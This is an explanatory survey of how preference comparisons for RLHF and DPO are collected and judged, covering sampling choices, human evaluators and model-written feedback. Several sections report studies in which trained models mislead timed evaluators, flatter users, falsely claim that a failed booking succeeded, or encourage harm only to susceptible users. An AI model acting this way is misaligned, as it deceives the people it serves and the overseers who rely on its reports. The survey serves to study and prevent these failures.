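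Pairs with better preferred answers usually also have a bigger reward gap between the two answers, so the two effects were tested separately. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points, with exactly the same preferred answers, added only 1.4 points to the win rate. Improving the preferred answers while holding the gap at about 3.5 added 8.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the rejected answers with ones from the policy. With good preferred answers, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. With poor preferred answers, the gain was only about two points. Scores on a truthfulness test fell by about two points in the stronger setting, so the chat score alone overstates the mixture's benefit. They kept the share low because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 report, had linked heavy use of on-policy data to unstable training.

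Their theory explains why rejected answers can matter so little. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When β is small, it gives every pair nearly the same weight. If the current policy writes the rejected answers, the updates that lower their log-probabilities cancel on average. For example, if a policy gives answer A 30% of the time and B 70%, a small change towards A raises the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.7 and lowers that of B at a rate of 0.3. The average change, weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. This leaves only imitation of the preferred answers. In their experiment, imitation alone reached 35.8% and DPO with fresh rejected answers reached 37.6%.

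Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred answers set a ceiling on performance. Their own formula suggests a looser limit. The best DPO fit multiplies each answer's reference probability by

(its share of the preferred answers / its share of the rejected answers)^(1/β)

and rescales. Suppose a good kind of answer makes up 60% of the preferred answers and 50% of both the rejected answers and the reference model's output. For simplicity, treat everything else as one other kind. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the good kind 60% of the time, just like the preferred data. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. So a policy can improve a great deal on pairs it wrote itself, provided the good kind of answer already occurs in them.

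Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this kind of improvement on the same Tülu 3 starting model. They replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model, then repeated the process with the improved model. The first-round model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. The second-round model beat the first-round model in 52.1% and ordinary DPO in 58.6%. These gains are small, and they don't fit a single quality score for each model, since under Bradley–Terry the first two figures imply about 55% for the last.

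### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the starting model. The same UltraFeedback pairs give Phi-2 better answers than its own to copy, but give Llama 3 worse ones. Much of what Sun and colleagues attribute to the stage of training may come from whose answers are better, which is close to Pan and colleagues' conclusion. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3's better answers helped the untrained Zephyr less than UltraFeedback's more varied ones did.

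The conflict seems sharper between Tajwar and colleagues, who find that fresh answers matter most when the policy is far from its target, and Sun and colleagues, whose weakest models did worst on them. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Tajwar and colleagues rewarded brevity, which a policy can learn gradually because a slightly shorter answer always scores slightly better, and their policy drew new samples at every step. In Sun and colleagues' work, Phi-2 had only two rounds and may have produced few good answers to select from. Being far from the target is a reason to sample often only if the policy sometimes produces answers that are closer to it.

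Tajwar and colleagues also found that DPO worked clearly better than imitating the preferred answers, while Pan and colleagues found the two almost equal. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the preferred answers came from the initial model, so training it to imitate them could hardly change it. Pan and colleagues instead trained their model to imitate the best of several models' answers. This difference may not fully explain the conflicting results, because DPO also outperformed imitation in an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers.

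A fixed model supplied the preferences in all of these comparisons, so none of them measured how people's judgments change as the candidates change. They show how to train on a judge's preferences but don't test whether the judge is right.

### Temperature, sample count and best against worst

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely by raising each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Suppose the apology depends on one early token and the policy chooses to apologize 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, that falls to about 95.5%, and the number of useful pairs in 10,000 rises from 198 to about 850. But the setting usually applies to every token in the answer, so it also produces mistakes the policy would not make in normal use. If judges reject the unapologetic answers for those mistakes, training on the extra pairs will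 wrongly favor apologizing.

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one answer is free of a common flaw. If 1% of answers lack the flaw, a set of eight samples contains at least one clean answer 8% of the time, and a set of 64 does so 47% of the time. The developer still has to find the clean answer. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with the flaw, it will rank the clean answer low. Judges who are shown only the top-ranked answers then won't see the evidence that could correct the reward model.

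Kim and colleagues analyzed best-of-K sampling, which draws K answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, in a simplified model where answers are numbers scattered around the policy's current guess. The policy's error is the distance from that guess to the right answer, in standard deviations of the scatter. With very large K, the chosen answer is almost exactly right. At an error of three standard deviations, pairing that answer with an ordinary sample gives about five times as much information as pairing two ordinary samples. Once the error is close to zero, it gives at least 25% less information than two ordinary samples, because the chosen answer no longer varies much. In this idealized setting, where the score used for choosing is the true reward, best-of-K is more useful early in training than late.

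A common recipe pairs the best answer with the worst. According to Pan and colleagues, an earlier study by Khaki and co-workers found that pairing the best answer with a random other one worked about as well. This fits Pan and colleagues' own finding that the rejected answer matters less than the preferred one. A rejected answer that is very different from the preferred one may still help DPO raise the preferred answer's probability. Tajwar and colleagues saw DPO lower the probability of both answers when a small model trained on two samples from the same source, but raise the preferred answer's probability when a larger model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute the increase partly to the clearer difference between the answers.

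Asking reviewers to compare the best answer with the worst is often a poor use of their time, though such pairs can suit policy training, where no reviewer has to label them. If reward scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst of eight answers differ by about 2.8 points on average, so the reward model already predicts the winner with 94% confidence. At that gap, a label carries about 0.05 units of information about a feature that only one answer has. At the average gap between two random answers, 1.1 points, it carries about 0.19.

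### Uncertain pairs and deliberate exploration

A pair isn't always worth sending to reviewers just because the reward model is unsure about it, since a prediction of 50% can mean two things. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons all predict 50%, they may agree that the answers are about equal. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but the existing data leave the question open and a label can help settle it. Christiano and colleagues showed people the pairs of clips on which a group of reward predictors disagreed most. They reported that this made results worse on some tasks, so it is not a safe default.

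Xiong and colleagues turned the idea into a theory of exploration. In their method, a main policy gives the best answers it can on the evidence so far, and a separate "enhancer" supplies the other half of each pair. The enhancer looks for answers whose comparison with the main policy's would be most informative. If answers differ in only one feature, the uncertainty of a new pair is

|d| / √(λ + sum of past d²)

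where d is the difference in that feature and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose past data contain 400 pairs that differ on an apology and four that differ on whether the answer gives a test for under-proofed bread. With λ = 1 and differences of one unit, the uncertainty is 0.05 for the apology and 0.45 for the test, so the enhancer favours pairs that differ on the test. A limit on KL divergence stops it from straying further from the main policy than the uncertainty justifies.

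The theory assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about features nobody has listed. In their practical version, Xiong and colleagues used variants of the main policy as the enhancer. They also state that exploration is unnecessary when the existing data cover the answers that matter, and that the second answer can then come from the reference model.

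Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this simpler arrangement can work without assuming good initial data. Each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one from the frozen reference model. After each label, the method refits its estimate of the judge's preferences and moves to the best policy under that estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty. The total shortfall from the best policy over T comparisons then grows only with the logarithm of T. For judges whose preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the earlier guarantee allowed the shortfall to grow with the square root of T and required deliberate exploration.

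The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can't raise or lower any answer's reference probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). The reference model therefore gives every answer that matters at least occasionally, so sampling from it is a form of exploration. The same factor multiplies the bound on the shortfall. It is 2.7 when β = 1, about 22,000 when β = 0.1, and about 485 million when β = 0.05. If the best policy gives an answer 20% of the time, the reference model must give it at least 7% of the time when β = 1, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 4 in 10 billion when β = 0.05.

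The two results are closer than their titles suggest. Greedy sampling is enough when the reference model gives good answers reasonably often, which the theorem guarantees only when β is large. Wu and colleagues also assume that their method can fit the true preferences, that the judge's preferences don't change, and that each update reaches its optimum. In their simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods, so the bound may be very pessimistic. Neither theorem covers a developer who compares only pairs of answers from the current policy, since both methods draw the second answer from elsewhere.

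### A way to divide 10,000 comparisons

The following split suits one round of human judging for a policy that already answers reasonably well. The proportions are based on the calculations and results above, but no experiment has tested these exact values. A developer should adjust them as the early labels come in.

| Comparisons | What the judge sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Current policy against outside answers, judged first | To find out which source is better |
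| 5,000 | Two ordinary samples from the current policy | To find the mistakes users would meet |
| 2,000 | Current policy against another model or a person's edit | To reveal flaws that nearly all the policy's answers share |
| 1,000 | Current policy against an earlier checkpoint | To catch habits that training has created |
| 1,000 | Pairs on which several reward models disagree | To settle questions the existing data leave open |
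| 500 | The reward model's favourite of 16 samples against a random one of the other 15 | To check whether people share its taste |

The developer uses the first 500 comparisons to run Sun and colleagues' test on 125 prompts, with four comparisons for each. Even if the four results for a prompt always agreed, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to recognize a policy like Phi-2 that loses 77% of the time. If the policy does lose that often, the developer should move most of the 5,000 comparisons to pairs of outside answers and try the policy's own answers again after a round of training.

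Otherwise, the 5,000 ordinary pairs should be the largest share because only they show how common each mistake is. The developer should not filter them by score or raise the temperature. If 99% of the policy's answers have a flaw, though, only about 99 of these pairs would contain one answer with the flaw and one without. The 2,000 outside comparisons would contain about 1,980 such pairs if none of the outside answers had the flaw. Using several outside models, and some human edits of the policy's own answers, makes the reward model less likely to treat one author's style as a sign of quality.

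The checkpoint comparisons would yield about 890 useful pairs for the apology habit that grew from 10% to 99%. If the policy has barely changed since the last round, the money for these comparisons is better spent on outside answers. The 1,000 disputed pairs are a small gamble, given Christiano and colleagues' mixed results, and reviewers will also find some of them hard to judge.

The last 500 test the answers that policy training is about to make more common. If the reward model predicts that the answers it scores higher will win 80% of the time and people choose them only 65%, the gap is about seven times the standard error. The developer should then correct the reward model before training the policy further on its scores.

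## Collecting human judgments of persuasive model answers

Some wrong answers look right to the people judging them. Training a model on their approval makes correct answers more common, but it also makes convincing errors more common relative to obvious ones, so judges in later rounds face errors that are harder to catch.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 35% are obviously wrong and 15% are convincingly wrong. Judges approve 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 70% of the convincingly wrong ones. As a simple model of training, let each round multiply the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescale the shares to total 100%. After two rounds, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 79%. The judges' false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they approve, also rises from 35% to 62%, even though their approval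 rate for each kind of answer stays the same.

A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that the model is getting worse. In this example, approved errors fall from 17.5% to about 13% of all answers. The harmful case is when judges can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, because approval can then rise every round without the answers becoming more correct.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

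*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the harmful case with human evaluators. In the reading task, the model receives a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. Readers without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the official tests for the problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

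The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO against three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

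The evaluators were 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students with Python experience. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in view, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

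| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from the earlier study | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The false positive rates were measured only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. In the first run, evaluators did worse than random guessing after training.

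Lower effort doesn't explain the result either. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the run, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own simple tests, which the code passed. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find because the code was more clearly structured.

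### What the control runs show about the cause

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the reward didn't depend on the quality of the arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". These controls are good evidence that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made the errors more convincing, but they don't show which imperfection was responsible.

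Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a likely candidate in the original code. During training, the reading model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages left out information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument without being able to check it against the text.

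Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with a general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but again left out or shortened the passages, as in the original, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

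Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real judges often can't check long documents either. The critics object that the paper never mentions these limits. Training on true correctness did raise reading accuracy, which favours the original paper. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy could have become more accurate, but training on the flawed rewards didn't make it so.

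The replication included no human evaluators, so it does not challenge the measured drop in their accuracy. But it seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such misleading answers in the reading task. The programming result is better supported because its reward was based on running real tests. However, the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment without those limits.

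*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on one of its benchmarks. This shows that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but the paper didn't measure whether judges got worse at spotting errors.

### Answers that agree with the user

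A wrong answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of it in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, then used logistic regression to estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though judges also rewarded truthfulness.

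Training can greatly amplify a six-point effect. If agreeing answers win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons and make up half of the reference model's output, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces them 92% of the time.

Agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tried to separate correct agreement from incorrect agreement by using a language model to grade both the validity of users' claims and how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The second row is calculated from the paper's figures and leaves out ties.

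| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap across all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Win rate of the more agreeable answer when the two differ | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, partly because most pairs in two of the data sets are ties. But tied pairs carry almost no information about agreement, so the second row is a better guide to what a model would learn from training. The last row matters most for sycophancy, and its results differ sharply between data sets.

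They suggest that the instructions to judges help explain the difference. Anthropic's workers chose as if they had written the request, and Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. This comparison is relevant to Lambert's question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, but it doesn't answer it, because the data sets also differ in prompts, models and participants.

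Separating the judge from the user solves only part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers about 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, while the other argued for it. The workers had not expressed the false belief themselves and had no internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

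This was a deliberately severe test, because each false answer was the best of 4,096 samples from a model instructed to agree with the user. It shows what strong selection can find, but not how often judges would see such answers in ordinary data. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

### Training on approval from users

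Users' ratings are a cheap alternative to paid comparisons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. Other language models simulated the users.

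In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had safety training.

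In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to those users while behaving normally with the rest. Suppose a harmful answer gets +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. A model that can't tell users apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 per harmful answer, so training would discourage such answers. But if the model can recognize the susceptible users, it gets +1 for each harmful answer it gives them, however rare they are. Their rarity only reduces the number of examples it can learn from.

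It also makes the problem easy to miss. A random sample of 500 users would include about ten susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. Continued safety training and filtering by a model judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how common it is in practice. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and wrote background details that made the susceptible ones recognizable. A model has fewer chances to exploit a personal weakness when paid reviewers judge someone else's conversation, though the reviewers can still miss a hidden booking failure. Chandna and colleagues, including Carroll, who led this experiment, accept that a production system has already learned from user feedback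 to mislead people. Their doubts are about standard training on paid reviewers' judgments.

### How models reach the judge

An annotator may ask a language model which answer is better and submit its choice. The developer then pays for a human judgment but receives the model's, including any biases it has. Wen and colleagues removed evaluators whose verdicts read like ChatGPT's, and disabled copying in the programming interface to make it harder to consult a model. Their screening cut the programming group from 20 people to 10, but it also removed careless workers, so these figures don't show how common the practice was.

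When some labels secretly come from a model, they can shift the training data toward that model's preferences. As a hypothetical example, suppose people are evenly split on whether answers should have headings, and a model prefers headings 70% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from that model, answers with headings win 56% of comparisons.

Using a chatbot only for a second opinion may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 13 language models to choose between two answers, then pressed them to switch. The median model switched 91% of the time. If an annotator mentions a tentative choice, the chatbot may just agree and offer better arguments for it.

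Models can also change a person's judgment without replacing it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments by Wilson and co-workers in which people received recommendations from a racially biased model. Participants' choices matched the model's preferences almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and participants resisted only when the bias was extreme.

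This is evidence that a model's advice can change an immediate decision. But the participants received explicit recommendations, so it doesn't show that reading thousands of a model's answers changes what an annotator considers good writing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that the altered decisions enter the next model's training data and make bias worse with each generation. That is plausible, but the hiring experiments did not follow any model through retraining.

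### Designing the judge's task

None of these studies tested different time limits, but three minutes was too short for Wen and colleagues' reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. A developer should run a pilot without a time limit, see when accuracy stops improving, and set the limit there. If that costs too much, it's better to buy fewer but more careful judgments, at least for factual questions, because many hurried ones can teach the reward model to prefer whatever looks right at a glance.

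Judges also need the documents behind an answer, a way to search for facts and, for programs, a good set of tests. The reward model needs the same documents, or it can't learn what the judges were checking. The best evidence is Chandna and colleagues' replication, where accuracy improved substantially only with the full passages, though this concerned models, not human judges. Access to tools alone isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run code, but they wrote tests too simple to catch many errors.

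Experts are worth paying for when spotting an error takes specialist knowledge. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already experienced and still approved many wrong answers, but the study didn't compare them with more or less qualified people. Adding more ordinary judges and taking a majority vote helps only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five independent judges approves a wrong answer 41% of the time, a majority approves it 33% of the time. At the 65% rate measured after training, the majority's approval rate rises to 77%, which is worse than relying on one judge.

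A "both are bad" option would let judges record flaws that both answers share, which an ordinary comparison discards. None of these studies measured its effect on training, so the argument for it is based on the Bradley–Terry arithmetic. The developer has to use the extra label separately, such as by training a second model to predict whether an answer is acceptable or by sending the prompt to an expert for a better answer. Judges should also have a "can't tell" option, because an answer nobody had time to verify isn't necessarily bad.

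A fluent written explanation can't confirm that a label reflects a considered preference. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer and labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected, and their explanations were as long as genuine ones. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page didn't show the two answers side by side.

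Judges' reasons still help show how they go wrong, and Wen and colleagues used them to identify people who agreed with the model blindly. Asking judges before they choose to name the claim they checked and the source they used should be more informative than asking for a general justification afterwards. Wu also recommends that judges commit to explicit criteria before choosing, but did not test this.

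The most direct way to find out whether judges can still catch errors is to give them hidden test items with known answers. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute, because it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu randomly reversed 10% of the training labels. Wen and colleagues screened evaluators on ten practice items each, but did not test whether hidden items improve the labels.

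The test items should include convincing errors from the latest policy, because a judge who catches an older model's mistakes may miss a newer model's. They should also include correct answers, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. With 100 wrong answers per round, a rise in the false positive rate from 41% to 65% would be about 3.5 times its standard error. Some items should be repeated each round with different judges, including new recruits. If experienced judges begin to differ from new ones on those items, exposure to the model's answers may have changed their standards. If both groups do equally well on the repeated items but worse on new ones, the answers have become harder to judge.

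Judges should not know which model wrote an answer, which round it came from or which answer the reward model prefers. Wen and colleagues hid the model's identity from all their judges, so they could not measure the benefit of blinding. The interface should also randomize which answer appears on the left. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

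## Using a model to write or assist the feedback

A model can help a reviewer by pointing out possible errors, or it can choose the better answer itself. In the extreme case, the policy scores its own answers and no person sees them. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for leaving more of the feedback to the model: expert labels are scarce and expensive, and people may have little left to teach a model that matches or exceeds them at a task. But the more the judge has in common with the policy, the more likely it is to approve the policy's mistakes.

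### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

Suppose a judge accidentally reverses its choice in 20% of comparisons. A clean answer that should beat a flawed one 73% of the time then wins about 64% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.57 points instead of 1. The smaller gap still favours the clean answer. Two equally good answers still each win half the time, so the accidents create no preference between them.

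Suppose a model judge picks the answer in its own style in 55% of equally good pairs. The reward model then learns a false edge of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points, for that style. These figures are calculated from the assumed 55% rate. With 1,000 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the edge runs from 0.08 to 0.33. With 100,000, it runs from 0.19 to 0.21, so more labels narrow the interval but don't remove the bias.

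Adding judges with the same taste strengthens the bias. If three judges each favour the style 55% of the time and otherwise err independently, their majority favours it 57.5% of the time, which raises the edge from 0.20 to 0.30 in log-odds. If two of the three have no preference, the edge falls to 0.10.

The judge can also share the policy's factual errors. If both learned the same wrong baking temperature, the judge will mark down the correct answer every time the question comes up.

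### Critiques that help a person

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Each critique quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them. A person can accept, edit or delete the comments before rating the answer.

To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They tested the bugs on an existing critic and were asked to use ones it missed at least once in three tries. They then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. These rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the critic with PPO. The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated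 tests.

The human critics and judges came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. The judges didn't know who had written the critiques they compared. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On errors ChatGPT had made on its own, the reported preference is 63%, but the sources differ on what was compared. In the paper's abstract, the figure is a preference for model critiques over human ones, while in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) it is a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ordinary ChatGPT's.

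A second contractor also preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT over those by people working alone more than 60% of the time. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, though still more than unaided people did. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but also to report more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance produces the best training labels.

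OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critiques may well have revealed real errors, but we can't tell how many from this comparison. The first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so they may have been worse to begin with, and some critiques may have misled the reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing imaginary bugs. Having people review the same selected answers without the critiques would separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the critiques.

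McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted labels, so the benefit to the next round is still an assumption. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same checkpoint, so it's plausible that they share blind spots. Suppose logic errors and security errors are equally common and reviewers miss half of each. If a critic reduces the share of logic errors missed to 10% but doesn't help with security, 83% of the errors that get through are security errors. There are fewer errors overall, but those that remain are more alike, so training can reinforce them more consistently. McAleese and colleagues raise this concern too, warning that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

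### Labels from a separate model under written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), people write the principles and a model applies them. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticize its answer for harmful content and rewrite it. They repeated this several times with randomly chosen principles, then trained a fresh model on the final rewrites.

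This first stage puts harmless answers among the candidates before comparisons begin, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce rare good samples.

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included a principle. The researchers combined these harmlessness labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both and used it for reinforcement learning.

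Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. Some of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier training data had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while those in the final test were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Training on human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

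Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize the better answer in 438 comparisons that the researchers had written or ranked. Accuracy rose with model size, and reasoning before choosing helped the larger models considerably. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers decided which answers were correct, so the results show that large models could apply the researchers' standards, which other people might not share.

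Anyone can read the roughly ten principles, and a developer can change one without hiring new annotators. But reading a principle doesn't show how a model applies it. A model judge told to prefer the answer that best respects privacy might consistently favour needless refusals, and no disagreement between labels would reveal this, because one judge supplied them all. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and warn that automating decisions could also obscure them.

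### Fresh labels from a related model

In Constitutional AI, a reward model trained on the comparisons does the scoring. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used the language-model judge throughout training. At each training step, the current policy wrote two answers to each prompt, the judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. The judge saw each pair in both orders so that position would not decide the result. The policy was the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was the largest.

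Three human raters evaluated the answers. The table compares this online DPO with ordinary DPO, which used existing human labels of answers written earlier. Quality is scored from 1 to 5.

| Task | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Average quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95, 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08, 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41, 3.57 |

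These results are impressive because people judged them, but they don't show that a model judges better than people do. Online DPO used fresh answers and a model judge, while offline DPO used old answers and human judges, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of fresh answers.

Another test varied the judge's size on the summarization task. When the judge was the same size as the policy, average quality was 3.41, about the same as with offline DPO (3.46) and standard RLHF (3.38). So fresh labels from an equally small judge roughly matched old human labels, and most of the improvement depended on a much larger judge.

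Another comparison supports using the judge itself during training. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on the large judge's labels of old answers. The resulting model won less than 30% of contests against a model trained by online DPO with the judge itself. Google's Gemini Pro decided these contests.

The judge's preferences also greatly changed the policy's behaviour. When the researchers instructed the judge to prefer helpful and very short answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and human raters' quality scores dropped from 4.08 to 3.26. This preference was intended, but nothing in the procedure would stop an unwanted one from spreading to the policy in the same way. Under the ordinary instructions, online DPO made answers significantly longer, though raters still scored them higher than the other methods' answers of similar length.

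A follow-up paper, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), asked the judge for scores instead of choices. The scores agreed with people more often than the choices did, and the paper's method outperformed Guo and colleagues' in automated evaluations. Scores show how much better one answer seems than another, but they still reflect the judge's bias.

### A policy that scores its own answers

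In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy judge its own answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model wrote the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

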